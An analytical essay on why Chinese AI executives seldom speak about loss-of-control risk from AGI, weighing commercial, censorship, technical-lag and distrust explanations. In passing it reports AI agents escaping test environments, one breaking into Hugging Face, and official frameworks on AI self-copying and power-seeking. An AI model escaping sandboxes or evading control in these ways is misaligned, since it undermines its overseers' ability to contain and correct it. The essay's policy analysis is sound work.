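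Liu Shengyu, another DeepSeek researcher, wrote a widely shared blog post in September 2026. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates his description of two possible futures. In one, AI raises everybody's standard of living and brings about communism. In the other, a few companies control the best AI, and a tiny minority merge with machines while everyone else makes do with something feeble. Liu expected AI to match his own programming work within six months or a year. He kept working because he thought other companies would build the same models anyway, which he called a "cruel arms race".

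Liu's fear resembles Liang's concern about one company taking everything, but Liu was far less confident that competition would prevent it. He named Anthropic as the company he least trusted with the most advanced AI. He did not mention AI escaping human control. Between them, Liang, Chen and Liu worry about who will own AI and who will lose their jobs. Loss of control may be missing from their remarks more because they share a view of what could go wrong than because of any rule about what they may say.

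### AGI without superintelligence

Thibodeau's impression is that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". In Silicon Valley slang, to be "pilled" on an idea is to believe in it strongly enough to act on it. He thinks these companies expect machines that can do what people do, but do not really expect machines that far exceed human ability, and he suspects that this shapes how they think about risk.

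Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, supports him. It reports that Chinese labs define AGI as "smart enough to do human work", not as a conscious or godlike system. A machine that does human work might cause unemployment, as Chen fears, but it isn't obvious why it would overpower anyone. Liang's staircase also fits. Its last step comes after the machine has learned to design its own successors, and his examples for that step were housework and care for the elderly.

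Wu's speech is the main evidence on the other side, since he named ASI and described an AI that surpasses people. Liang doesn't fit perfectly either. He told the investors that he saw no limit to what language models could gain from growing larger. A machine that can do any human work and build a better version of itself will surpass the human level unless something stops it. Liang accepted the steps that lead American researchers to worry about superintelligence, but did not draw their conclusion.

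Liang may have reasoned that if the change is slow and continuous, people will have time to notice problems and correct them. But he also said that progress would be non-linear because AI would speed up its own development. Faster progress would leave less time for correction, and he did not discuss which effect would be stronger. Much of his disagreement with the Americans is about how quickly this acceleration would happen.

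Thibodeau's view is the most convincing version of the commercial explanation. Wu argued for AGI by pointing to the size of the world's wage bill. A company that thinks of AGI as a replacement for paid labour will naturally think of its dangers as problems of labour and income. Business culture would then influence what executives imagine when they hear "AGI", even at companies that discuss it constantly. Thibodeau offers only an impression, and he thinks attitudes could change quickly.

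### Borrowing American safety work

Chorzempa instead attributes the quiet to the Chinese labs' expectation that they can "piggyback" on American safety work. This is his interpretation, and none of the labs has announced such a policy.

Liang made a similar point about technology in general, telling the investors that being behind has an advantage because a follower has more time and can use clever methods on problems that others have already worked through. He described the gap with the United States as 12 to 18 months, then as 6 to 12 months, and finally as about two years, with a twentieth of the computing power. The same reasoning could apply to safety, though he did not say so.

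Chinese companies can borrow American safety methods only while they are behind, and as they catch up they will have less to borrow for their most advanced models. Liang wants to cut the gap with American companies to six months or even three, and hopes to overtake them in some areas. A developer three months behind would have to understand, copy and test a safety method in that time, assuming the American lab had published it at all.

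Publishing models openly also makes misuse harder to control. American labs protect their strongest models partly by keeping them on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse and cut off customers. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, and Liang said that even the strongest would probably be open. Once someone has downloaded a model, DeepSeek can no longer monitor or withdraw that copy. Safety training would still help, but the new owner can remove much of it with further training. Liang talked at length about how openness affects profits and said he was glad to help others run the models, but he did not mention that releasing a model is irreversible.

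### What companies have signed and published

Chinese companies have said more about severe risks in written commitments than their founders have in speeches. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories promise to decide in advance what level of severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below that level. MiniMax joined later. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data, be more open about what the models can do and support research on the safety of advanced AI, but did not promise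 to stop developing or deploying a model if its risks were too high.

DeepSeek had therefore signed a safety pledge 17 months before Liang spoke to investors for nearly four hours without using the word. Signing takes little effort and pleased an official body, so it is weak evidence of what a company believes, but it is better evidence of what a company is allowed to say. A domestic alliance close to the state asked companies to make public promises about the safety of advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with a general ban on the subject. But a statement agreed on by seventeen companies carries much less risk than one a founder improvises in an interview.

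The risk assessments that companies publish are mostly about misuse. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, published in Nature in September 2025, included a safety evaluation. The researchers rated the model on its own as moderately safe, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and warned that users could trick it into giving dangerous instructions, such as plans for making explosives. Zhipu's search for security flaws with outside teams in 2026 also dealt with misuse. Engineers can test for such dangers today, and customers and regulators ask about them. Testing whether a model might resist human control is harder, and a company would first need to think that it could happen.

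## Censorship and the limits on what executives can say

Some Chinese executives may believe that AI could escape human control but not dare to say so. In its strongest form, the censorship explanation holds that the state punishes people in business for public statements it dislikes, that nobody knows in advance which statements those will be, and that saying the wrong thing about AI would be especially risky because the leadership has made AI a national priority. A sensible executive therefore avoids the whole subject. This requires no ban or official order, so outsiders might find no trace of censorship even if it fully explained the executives' silence.

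In the June 2026 article for Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang quotes the technology analyst Afra Wang on who decides the purpose of AI in China: "The companies build. The state then decides what it has been built for." On this view, an executive who warned that AI could end civilisation would be doing officials' job, even if the warning was right. Eddie Wu of Alibaba doesn't fit this well, since he asked in public how people should live alongside machines more intelligent than they are. But his answer was optimistic, so officials had little reason to object to it.

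### Jack Ma and the Ant Group listing

The best-known executive to have suffered for speaking out is Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay. On 24 October 2020, Ma told a Shanghai finance conference attended by senior officials that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality because they lent only against collateral. He compared the Basel Accords, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, to a club for old people. He also complained that regulators worried too much about risk and did too little for development.

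Ant was about to raise roughly $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, in what would have been the largest share listing in history. On 2 November regulators summoned Ma and Ant's top managers. The next day, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended its part of the listing and Ant halted the Hong Kong part. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its dominant position. Ma largely withdrew from public life. Yaqiu Wang calls this a five-year disappearance, which slightly overstates it, because Ma gave a short video talk to rural teachers in January 2021 and attended Xi's meeting with private entrepreneurs in February 2025. Liang Wenfeng and Unitree's Wang Xingxing also attended that meeting, and Yaqiu Wang describes both founders as careful not to seem larger than their work.

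The authorities acted against Ma through their ordinary powers over his companies, without charging him with saying anything illegal. AI companies are subject to the same kinds of powers, because they need approval for their chatbots and share listings, and some rely on public contracts.

Regulators also had reasons to stop Ant that had nothing to do with the speech. Ant arranged an enormous volume of consumer loans but kept only about 2 percent of them on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers had defaulted. On the day they summoned Ma, regulators published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of such loans themselves. Without the speech, Ant might have listed and faced the rules later, but nobody outside the government can be sure.

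Ma's complaint was also almost the opposite of a warning about AI. He accused officials of being too cautious, while an executive who talked about catastrophe would be asking them for more caution. The only similarity would be that both contradicted officials in public. Yaqiu Wang gives a more recent example from the AI industry. The authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while investigating its sale to Meta, and then blocked the sale. That case was about a deal, not speech, so it gives founders a reason to fear looking independent but not to fear any particular subject.

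### Why vague limits produce self-censorship

Generative AI companies in China must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that threatens national security or social stability, and officials decide afterwards what those words cover. Without a list of forbidden subjects, executives can't tell exactly where the limit is, so they stay well away from it. They also see others punished but seldom learn why, as with Jack Ma, so they have to guess which part of the person's behaviour led to the punishment.

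A founder can consider punishment very unlikely and still decide not to talk about AI catastrophe. Suppose a founder thinks there is one chance in 500 that a remark on the subject will anger somebody powerful, and that the damage would come to 5 billion yuan in lost contracts and a delayed listing. The expected cost of the remark is then 10 million yuan. The expected benefit is close to nothing, because Chinese customers and investors don't reward such warnings.

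The commercial and censorship explanations strengthen each other. The less a company would gain from warning about AGI risk, the less fear it takes to keep its executives quiet. It would take a much bigger threat to silence an American lab whose staff and customers expect its leaders to discuss danger. A Chinese founder who says nothing may not know which of the two reasons was decisive.

Executives can learn something about the limits from what censors remove. Yaqiu Wang lists censored articles whose writers urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. The authorities also deleted posts by Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University who had criticised surveillance and a planned national online identity system, and suspended her account. These writers criticised a policy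 or its results, and none warned that AI might escape human control.

Some harms are easier to discuss. Wang accepts that worries about fraud and lost jobs appear in Chinese public debate, especially when people present them as matters of responsible governance. Liu Qingfeng, who founded the speech-recognition company iFlytek and sits in the national legislature, has called for a special insurance programme for workers who lose their jobs to AI, according to an article in Lawfare. He made the proposal through an official channel, and the state would run the programme. But Reuters' *China Inc Deploys 'Quiet' Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026) found that firms replacing workers with AI tools cut jobs quietly and avoid mass layoffs to preserve stability.

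Fear could also affect what executives say in private. Nathan Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, describes a system that covers private as well as public communication. If executives assume that officials can listen to a closed meeting, their silence there is weaker evidence against censorship as the cause. But Liang told investors in private about "non-compliant" chips, so at least one founder did not act as if officials could be listening.

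### What the internet regulator's campaigns forbid

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, often runs campaigns against particular kinds of content. The campaign closest to a limit on pessimism about AI began in September 2025, when the regulator set out to remove "pessimistic and negative sentiments". Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025) reports that the regulator accused four major influencers, including the livestreamer Hu Chenfeng, of promoting antagonism and anxiety. Observers linked the campaign to youth unemployment, which had reached 18.9 percent that August. According to Shijie Wang's *Beijing’s War on ‘Negative Energy’* (2025), the regulator now treats frustration over jobs, relations between men and women, and social anxiety as a threat to national security.

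Officials could easily apply these categories to AI, because telling young people that machines will take their jobs spreads anxiety about employment, and telling them that machines may kill everyone spreads even more anxiety. But neither account of the campaign mentions talk about AI. When the regulator announced a month of stricter policing before the Spring Festival in February 2026, it listed negative sentiment and the misuse of AI as separate problems. *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (Jiang Chenglong, 2026) includes gender antagonism and fears about marriage and having children among its examples of negative sentiment.

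The regulator has also run a campaign specifically about AI. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported on its launch on 30 April. The campaign targeted disinformation made with AI, content harmful to children, distorted versions of classic literature, and "digital swill", low-grade material that AI produces in bulk. By early September the regulator had removed more than 5.6 million items and punished more than 49,000 accounts, according to its progress report. In one group of cases, people had used AI to fake disaster scenes, and the regulator accused them of stirring up panic. Their offence was deceiving people with AI, and none of the published cases involved anyone who had warned about AI.

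No directive or campaign against pessimistic or alarming talk about AI risk turned up. One may still exist, because censors also privately instruct platforms and editors, and few of those instructions become public. Articles in party and state outlets are better evidence, since their editors know the instructions.

### Official warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials began to describe the danger in writing almost two years before Xi spoke about it. In September 2024 a committee working under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance published an AI safety framework. The framework said that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the September 2025 version added that this scenario could begin with a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence,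 and it also added the principle of "preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website then explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival. In May 2026 the regulator's guidelines for AI agents listed "operational loss of control" among the security risks and gave users the final say over an agent's decisions.

Xi himself raised the risk of losing control of AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls the speech his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He had warned of loss of control in January, but about future technologies in general. In July, Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to remain under human control at all times. He also urged countries to oppose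 the use of national security as an excuse in AI policy, according to an essay by Chen Zhimin in the People's Daily.

The analysts disagree about how much to read into this. Arcesati thinks it is unclear whether Chinese leaders share Western researchers' worry that an AI might pursue goals its makers never intended. An essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech used a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's own judgement. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a real shift. In the past, Chinese leaders put safety near the end of their remarks because Chinese models lagged and catastrophe seemed distant. Lu thinks that now those models are close to the best, China has to show it understands the dangers if it wants to lead the world on AI.

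Officials also use the language of AI risk for purposes that have little to do with AI escaping human control. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that on 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke thinks Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart (*AI Armageddon looks different from China*, The Straits Times, 2026). China Media Project similarly doubts that the safety pledge DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and others signed in December 2024 shows agreement with Western concerns.

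That caution is harder to apply to an article in Qiushi, the party's leading theory journal, on 16 November 2026. Under the name Qing Yuan, Qiushi warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint. It said that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not intend, and could even threaten human survival. This summarizes the American argument, including the explosion that many Chinese researchers doubt. Qiushi's website published the passage again on 27 November.

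The sentence is a small part of a long essay on global governance and comes after mentions of deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan uses it to argue that no country can manage AI alone, and blames unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs. The essay does not ask China to slow down. But editors at the party's journal would hardly have printed a warning of human extinction twice in two weeks if the subject were forbidden.

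Other state outlets have carried the American warnings as news. On 10 September Guangming Online, the website of a party newspaper, ran a Global Times report that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. David Cowhig (2026) translated it under the headline "Doomsday Warning" in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. Readers of the official press could therefore learn what the Americans feared.

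### Zhang Hongjiang and Liu Shengyu

People in the industry have also published warnings without visible trouble. The clearest came from Zhang Hongjiang, a partner at the venture capital firm Source Code Capital. He founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2018 and once ran the software company Kingsoft. He spoke to the state-owned outlet Yicai at a forum in Singapore, and its English edition, Yicai Global, published the interview on 29 September 2026 as *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*.

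Zhang called the growth of AI's abilities frightening and spending on safety far from adequate. He worried most about an incident in July, when OpenAI agents got out of their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, although nobody had designed them to do harm. He said most research money in nuclear power now goes to safety, and thought AI would be harder to control. Satellites and seismic sensors can detect nuclear facilities and tests, but software leaves no such traces. A few states also control most nuclear testing, whereas many companies build AI and put commercial success first.

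Zhang went further than most Chinese officials. He wanted the industry to focus more on testing models for reliability and less on extending what they can do. He accepted that other countries might catch up with one that paused, but said, "National interests must yield in the face of risks to humanity's future survival." His remarks are hard to reconcile with any rule against alarming talk about AI. They are weaker evidence of what the head of a Chinese lab could safely say, because Zhang is an investor and does not run a company whose models need approval. He was also speaking abroad, about the whole world, in an article that most Chinese readers would not see.

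In a 13 September post on his WeChat blog, written for a Chinese audience, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu openly censored himself. He predicted two futures, starting with communism. He wrote that people would live much better under it, then broke off to add in parentheses, "I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise." The post was still online five days later, according to Irene Zhang, who translated the passage. Huxiu, 36Kr and Yicai had covered it sympathetically, and DeepSeek had not asked him to remove it.

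Liu stopped without being ordered to, because he guessed what a censor might object to. This fits the censorship explanation of how executives behave. But he stopped at the subject of communism. The party regards itself as the authority on what communism means, so an engineer takes a risk by describing its arrival in his own words. Liu did not hesitate to describe the other future, in which a few companies control the best AI. Judging from this post, he thought this pessimistic forecast was safer to share than an optimistic one about communism.

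However, Liu chose a safe target. He blamed American companies for the dark future, and compared the prospect of Anthropic controlling AGI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He presented DeepSeek as part of the remedy. A post that accused DeepSeek or Alibaba of endangering humanity might not have stayed online for five days, and the Chinese press would probably have been less sympathetic. Liu also didn't write about loss of control, so his post doesn't directly show how censors treat warnings about it.

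### What executives said before and after July 2026

If executives stayed quiet because the subject was forbidden, they should have started talking about it after Xi raised it in a public speech. The table compares what several of them said before and after 17 July 2026.

| Speaker | Before Xi's speech | After Xi's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Li, Baidu | Agreed that there should be guardrails; doubted AGI | Warned of an investment bubble |
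| Tang Jie, Zhipu | Spoke of research on keeping superintelligence to human purposes | Said that self-improving AI could create new risks for human oversight |
| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | Said that the company built humanoids because they made money | Said that safety would become a serious challenge as robots spread |
| DeepSeek | Chen Deli feared unemployment; Liang did not mention AGI's dangers to investors | Liu Shengyu feared unemployment and concentrated power |

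Executives have said little more since the speech. Tang's warning is the most relevant change, but he had been interested in the problem for years. Li's later warning was about money rather than danger, and Wang Xingxing was talking about accidents with robots. Eric Xu of Huawei mentioned the dangers in September, but only to say Chinese labs could not yet perceive them.

This comparison is small and includes only executives whose remarks reached the press. A better test would collect every speech and earnings call by the same executives in the six months before and after the speech and count the references to loss of control. Fewer than five months have passed since the speech, and some executives may be waiting to see what officials do next.

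It is also uncertain when executives got official permission to talk about loss of control, if they needed it. They arguably had it from September 2024, when the first framework came out. Lin Junyang, an engineer at Alibaba, evidently did not think he had to wait for Xi's speech, since he made his remark about an AI throwing a bomb six months earlier, in January 2026.

Even if Chinese executives had become much more talkative in the autumn, it would be hard to say whether they were responding to Xi's speech or to other events in the same months. Zhang Hongjiang attributed his alarm to OpenAI's escaped agents, not to the speech. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, so the problem was no longer confined to American models.

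The small change counts against the idea that executives were held back mainly by fear of a forbidden topic. It fits the commercial explanation, which predicts little change until customers or investors begin to ask. It fits the technical-lag explanation less well if Lu is right that the narrowing gap made officials take safety more seriously, because it should have affected the people who build the models too.

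### Whether officials can say what executives cannot

Defenders of the censorship explanation can answer that Xi's freedom to discuss AI risk does not extend to executives such as Robin Li. Qing Yuan writes in Qiushi that AI could threaten human survival, and proposes international governance in which China plays a leading part. When a founder gives the same warning, listeners will ask why the company is still building AI, why regulators approved its last model and why the government wants AI in every factory. An official's warning supports state policy, but a founder's may sound like criticism of it. If so, discussing AI catastrophe would be dangerous only when it called a national priority into question.

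The known cases of punishment support this. Ma criticised regulators, Lao criticised surveillance, and the AI articles that censors removed questioned policy or its effects. Liu and Zhang Hongjiang, who had no trouble, aimed their warnings at American companies or at the world in general. The state security minister could warn of AI risks in September while Beijing rejected American calls for a slowdown, and Chinese executives would have noticed that the leadership welcomed warnings about risk but not calls to slow down.

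But an executive who wanted to mention the danger could do so with almost no risk by quoting Xi on the need to keep AI under human control. Business leaders readily repeat other official phrases, such as "new quality productive forces". A founder could use Xi's words to introduce the company's own research on the problem, as Tang came close to doing in the autumn. If many executives were worried and only looking for a safe way to say so, more of them would probably have quoted him by now.

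The reply therefore explains much better why no prominent Chinese founder has asked China to slow down than why so few mention the danger at all. Zhang Hongjiang comes closest to an exception, since he wanted effort to shift from making models stronger to making them safe. He was able to say so in a state-owned outlet, but he did not have a lab of his own at risk.

Some executives may fear regulation more than punishment. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. A founder who announced that the next model might be dangerous would give the regulator a reason to delay it. This is an ordinary business calculation, though it matters more where a company needs the state's approval to release a chatbot to the public. It lies between the two explanations, because the executive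 keeps quiet to protect sales from what an official might do.

### Why nobody organises against AI

Yaqiu Wang's article in Lawfare is mainly about the public. Its strongest argument, which does not depend on executives being afraid, is that the Chinese state has dismantled the organisations that could press companies and politicians about AI. In the United States, digital rights groups, trade unions, environmental campaigners and parents all do this, and some have gone to court. Since Xi came to power in 2012, the Chinese state has crushed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. Chinese users can complain online about fraud or lost jobs, but they have no independent groups to turn the complaints into pressure. AI makes this worse, because platforms can use it to spot sensitive posts before they spread, and facial recognition makes it harder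 for protesters to meet.

Not everyone attributes the public's quiet to censorship. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites a Stanford report in which more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans. The enthusiasm seems real, but among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, fear can look like optimism. A worker who rushes to learn an AI tool may like it or be terrified of being left behind. Researchers can't distinguish the two using surveys that cover only whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

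The lack of organised resistance could make Chinese executives quieter even if they have nothing to fear. American executives talk about catastrophe partly because reporters, politicians and their own staff keep bringing it up. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic spread fear of AI well beyond the industry, as Irene Zhang notes, while people in China looked on sceptically. Chinese founders face far fewer people who can demand an answer. This cause is still political, because the state removed many of those people, but it keeps executives quiet by reducing how often they are asked about the risk rather than by punishing them for what they say.

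Organised pressure can't fully explain the difference between the countries. Altman warned about superintelligence in 2015, before he had a chatbot to sell and long before parents were suing over chatbots, and he was not responding to campaigners. Such pressure better explains why American executives have to keep talking about the subject. Robin Li faced that kind of question in his interview with Time, but Time is an American magazine.

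## What Chinese executives and commentators said when US leaders called for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the leading labs should improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk agreed within hours, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would take similar steps. The commercial explanation assumes that AGI's dangers seldom come up for Chinese executives. These statements raised the dangers for everybody in the industry at once, and Cowhig's translation shows that the official Chinese press had already reported the fears of Anthropic's researchers. The commercial explanation therefore doesn't account for an executive who stayed quiet afterwards.

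The test is imperfect because Amodei made it awkward for any Chinese executive to agree with him. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" and urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines for making them. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centres abroad. A Chinese founder who endorsed the essay would have endorsed restrictions on their own company.

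### Who replied

Officials answered first, when China's commerce ministry said on 14 September that the essay showed once again that the United States wants "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan (2026) remarks in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated one chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy.

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the same day that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) summarised this as Beijing calling Amodei's warning fearmongering. But Guo was answering a question about whether a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American security, so he may not have been dismissing the idea that people could lose control of AI.

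Other official texts from that week give mixed evidence of official concern about AGI risk. The Straits Times noted that the state security minister's essay of 13 September put social stability first among AI's dangers and did not mention human extinction. A few days later the authorities published the third edition of China's AI safety framework, which covers autonomous agents and recursive self-improvement. The researcher Gabriel Wagner, quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

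Only one head of a large Chinese technology company seems to have replied directly to the US leaders that month. The other industry replies came from an investor and an employee.

| Who | What they wanted | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Xu, rotating chairman of Huawei | Faster development in China, balanced against risk | Chinese developers may be too far behind to perceive the risks |
| Zhang Hongjiang, investor | More effort on safety and less on stronger models | OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test |
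| Liu Shengyu, researcher at DeepSeek | Powerful AI that is open and cheap for everyone | He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI with it |
| Heads of Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Tencent | No known reply | None |

Some of the seven may have replied in a staff letter or a Chinese interview that foreign reporters missed. Tang Jie of Zhipu said that autumn that self-improving AI could create risks for human oversight, but he was explaining why the technology matters and did not call for a slowdown. Global Times interviewed analysts and academics for *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), its investigation of the American proposal.

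### Eric Xu's answer

Xu spoke to reporters in Shanghai on 17 September, during Huawei's annual conference. According to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026), he said American developers have so much computing power that "maybe only they themselves know where they are". He said they may therefore perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot, and that Chinese developers may need to "speed up their pace" until they "could also feel the risks". He added that the industry has to balance developing AI against managing its dangers.

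*美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (快科技, 2026), a Chinese account, sets out the order of events more plainly. It reports Xu as saying that Chinese developers should first catch up, and that they would then be able to sense the dangers of the most advanced AI and would naturally come to the same judgment as the American leaders. He also said that, at a minimum, AI should serve good purposes and nobody should use it to harm the public.

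Xu hedged nearly every sentence, and some of the coverage left the hedges out. Stan points out that the New York Post reported him as saying Chinese researchers must go faster. Xu did not deny the risks or accuse the Americans of inventing them. His reply was among the most polite Chinese responses to Amodei.

The conclusion still doesn't follow from the premise. If American labs can see dangers that Chinese labs cannot, Chinese labs could ask what the Americans have seen, or prepare for it before their own models get that far, instead of speeding up. Xu's argument needs a further assumption, and there are at least three candidates. He may think that nobody outside the American labs can check their reports, which would fit his remark that only those labs know how advanced their models are. He may expect the first signs of danger to be mild enough for developers to correct in time. Or he may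 think that catching up matters more than avoiding the danger.

Huawei also has a commercial interest in rapid AI development. It is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment that developers need for training advanced AI, so a slowdown would mean fewer orders. On the day he spoke, Xu said that Huawei could not make enough equipment to meet Chinese demand, so it did not need more customers that autumn. But Huawei was planning a decade ahead and would not want demand to stop growing. That week it forecast that AI agents would account for more than 90 percent of the world's AI processing traffic by 2035.

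### The technical-lag explanation

People with no commercial stake also support Xu's premise. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the Wall Street Journal that because progress is faster in the United States, people at American labs "may see more dangerous things than people in Chinese labs". On this view, some dangerous behaviour appears only in models more capable than those Chinese labs have built, so their engineers see little that alarms them and do not press their chief executives to speak out. Martin Chorzempa suggests that Chinese labs expect to borrow American safety work, which would give them another reason not to look for such behaviour.

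In June 2026 Shen reported an estimate that Chinese models were only 100 days behind American ones. The event that most alarmed the industry, the escape of OpenAI's agents, came in July. If the estimate is right and the gap has stayed the same, Chinese labs should have had equally capable models between early October and early November 2026. Liang Wenfeng's longest estimate of the gap, two years, would move that date to the summer of 2028. The 100-day estimate may understate the gap, since outsiders can compare only the models that companies show them, and Xu suspected that the American labs were further ahead than anyone could tell.

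Chinese developers have already seen some warning signs. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a recent DeepSeek paper, which Liang co-authored, warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Moonshot's Kimi K3 also got around the limits of a test environment. Thorbecke adds that Chinese companies have put significantly more resources into agents, the kind of system that caused the trouble in July. Qian has argued that China is further along with self-improving AI than many Westerners realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

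The DeepSeek paper is especially hard to reconcile with Xu's account. Liang put his name to a warning about agents in a technical paper, yet he had said nothing of the kind to investors in May. The paper is about untrustworthy agents, a much narrower concern than human extinction. But Liang's example still shows that a founder can see a problem, write about it for engineers and leave it out when speaking to other people.

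A larger problem is that people can worry about AI without having seen it do anything alarming. Altman based his 2015 warning on reasoning about what a more intelligent machine might do, and a Chinese founder could have reasoned the same way without any computing power. Falling behind explains why Chinese executives have fewer incidents to report, but not why so few of them were moved by arguments that anyone can read.

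China's lag in AI may also influence executives through government policy. Singer and Sheehan find that since 2017 Chinese policy has swung between controlling AI and promoting it, partly depending on how far behind the country believes it is. When leaders feel behind, they favour growth, and executives can see which kind of talk is welcome. This might keep executives quiet about AGI risk even at a company whose own models are close to the best.

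### Distrust of the messenger

Some Chinese commentators accept that AI may be dangerous but distrust the people issuing the warnings. Their accusations concern money and power.

On 18 September, Global Times argued that the US calls for a slowdown had commercial motives. It said that while Amodei called for restraint, Anthropic was signing computing contracts worth more than $180 billion with Lambda, Nscale and Amazon Web Services, besides paying SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month. OpenAI, which endorsed the slowdown, had released GPT-6 Astra only days earlier. Amodei's essay also appeared the day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion in a share listing, and the technology analyst Zhang Xiaorong said that a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like "responsible leadership". Zhang also thought the leading companies wanted to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting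 institutional barriers", because they can afford safety tests and audits and newcomers cannot.

The point about rules is the strongest, and it isn't made only in China. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, also complained of "regulatory capture". The point about conduct is weaker. A company can want everyone to slow down but refuse to do it alone because its rivals would take the lead. The timing is also ambiguous. Anthropic warned investors about existential dangers in the prospectus for its listing, which is a strange way to attract buyers if the warnings are only advertising, but companies also list risks there to protect themselves from lawsuits. Global Times shows that a slowdown would benefit Anthropic, but not that this is why Amodei asked for one.

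The accusation about power relies on Amodei's own words. He wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", and he supported chip controls in the same essay that proposed China eventually accept similar limits on pace. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, told Global Times that Amodei was asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. That is a fair description. Amodei could answer that a larger lead gives the leaders time to slow down safely, but a company that would remain behind for good has little reason to want that. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and was not receptive to a pause shaped by American firms.

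Irene Zhang explains in ChinaTalk why the suspicion is so strong. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul over the summer, she told a Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years that Amodei sincerely believes democracies must lead in AI. The attendee was baffled that the explanation could be so simple. Zhang writes that Chinese political analysts tend to look for Americans' motives in balance sheets and polls, and to search for a coordinated plot against China. Their methods are sound enough, but the analysts miss how sincerely some Americans hold their beliefs.

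Zhang describes Chinese technologists differently. In Zhang's account, they thought until recently that they shared their American colleagues' hopes and practical attitude to business, and they are furious to discover that some Americans believe the two countries are in a new Cold War. Liu Shengyu's attack on Anthropic was one example of this anger, and the comments beneath it overwhelmingly supported him. If Zhang is right, the anger is too new to explain the silence of earlier years. Robin Li recalled that the 2023 American campaign for a six-month pause had no Chinese counterpart, and that campaign did not ask for export controls.

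Distrust also explains a refusal to slow down much better than it explains silence about AGI risk. An executive who thought that Anthropic was using safety as a weapon could say so, and point out that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were American. Liu did something like this when he argued that the most advanced AI was too important to leave to Anthropic. But a founder who criticises another company's dangerous model invites questions about their own.

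### Confidence that the state could switch it off

Lily Kuo's New York Times article *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) adds a largely domestic reason, the belief that if an AI went rogue, Beijing could shut it down, black out the internet and arrest the people responsible. According to a summary by the Ukrainian site ZN.UA (2026), Kuo writes that many in China find it almost unthinkable that the Communist Party could lose control of a technology, since the Party brought the internet under control and locked down whole cities during the pandemic. The writer Afra Wang told Kuo that a party able to cut the power to a city at once is hard to frighten with something inside a computer.

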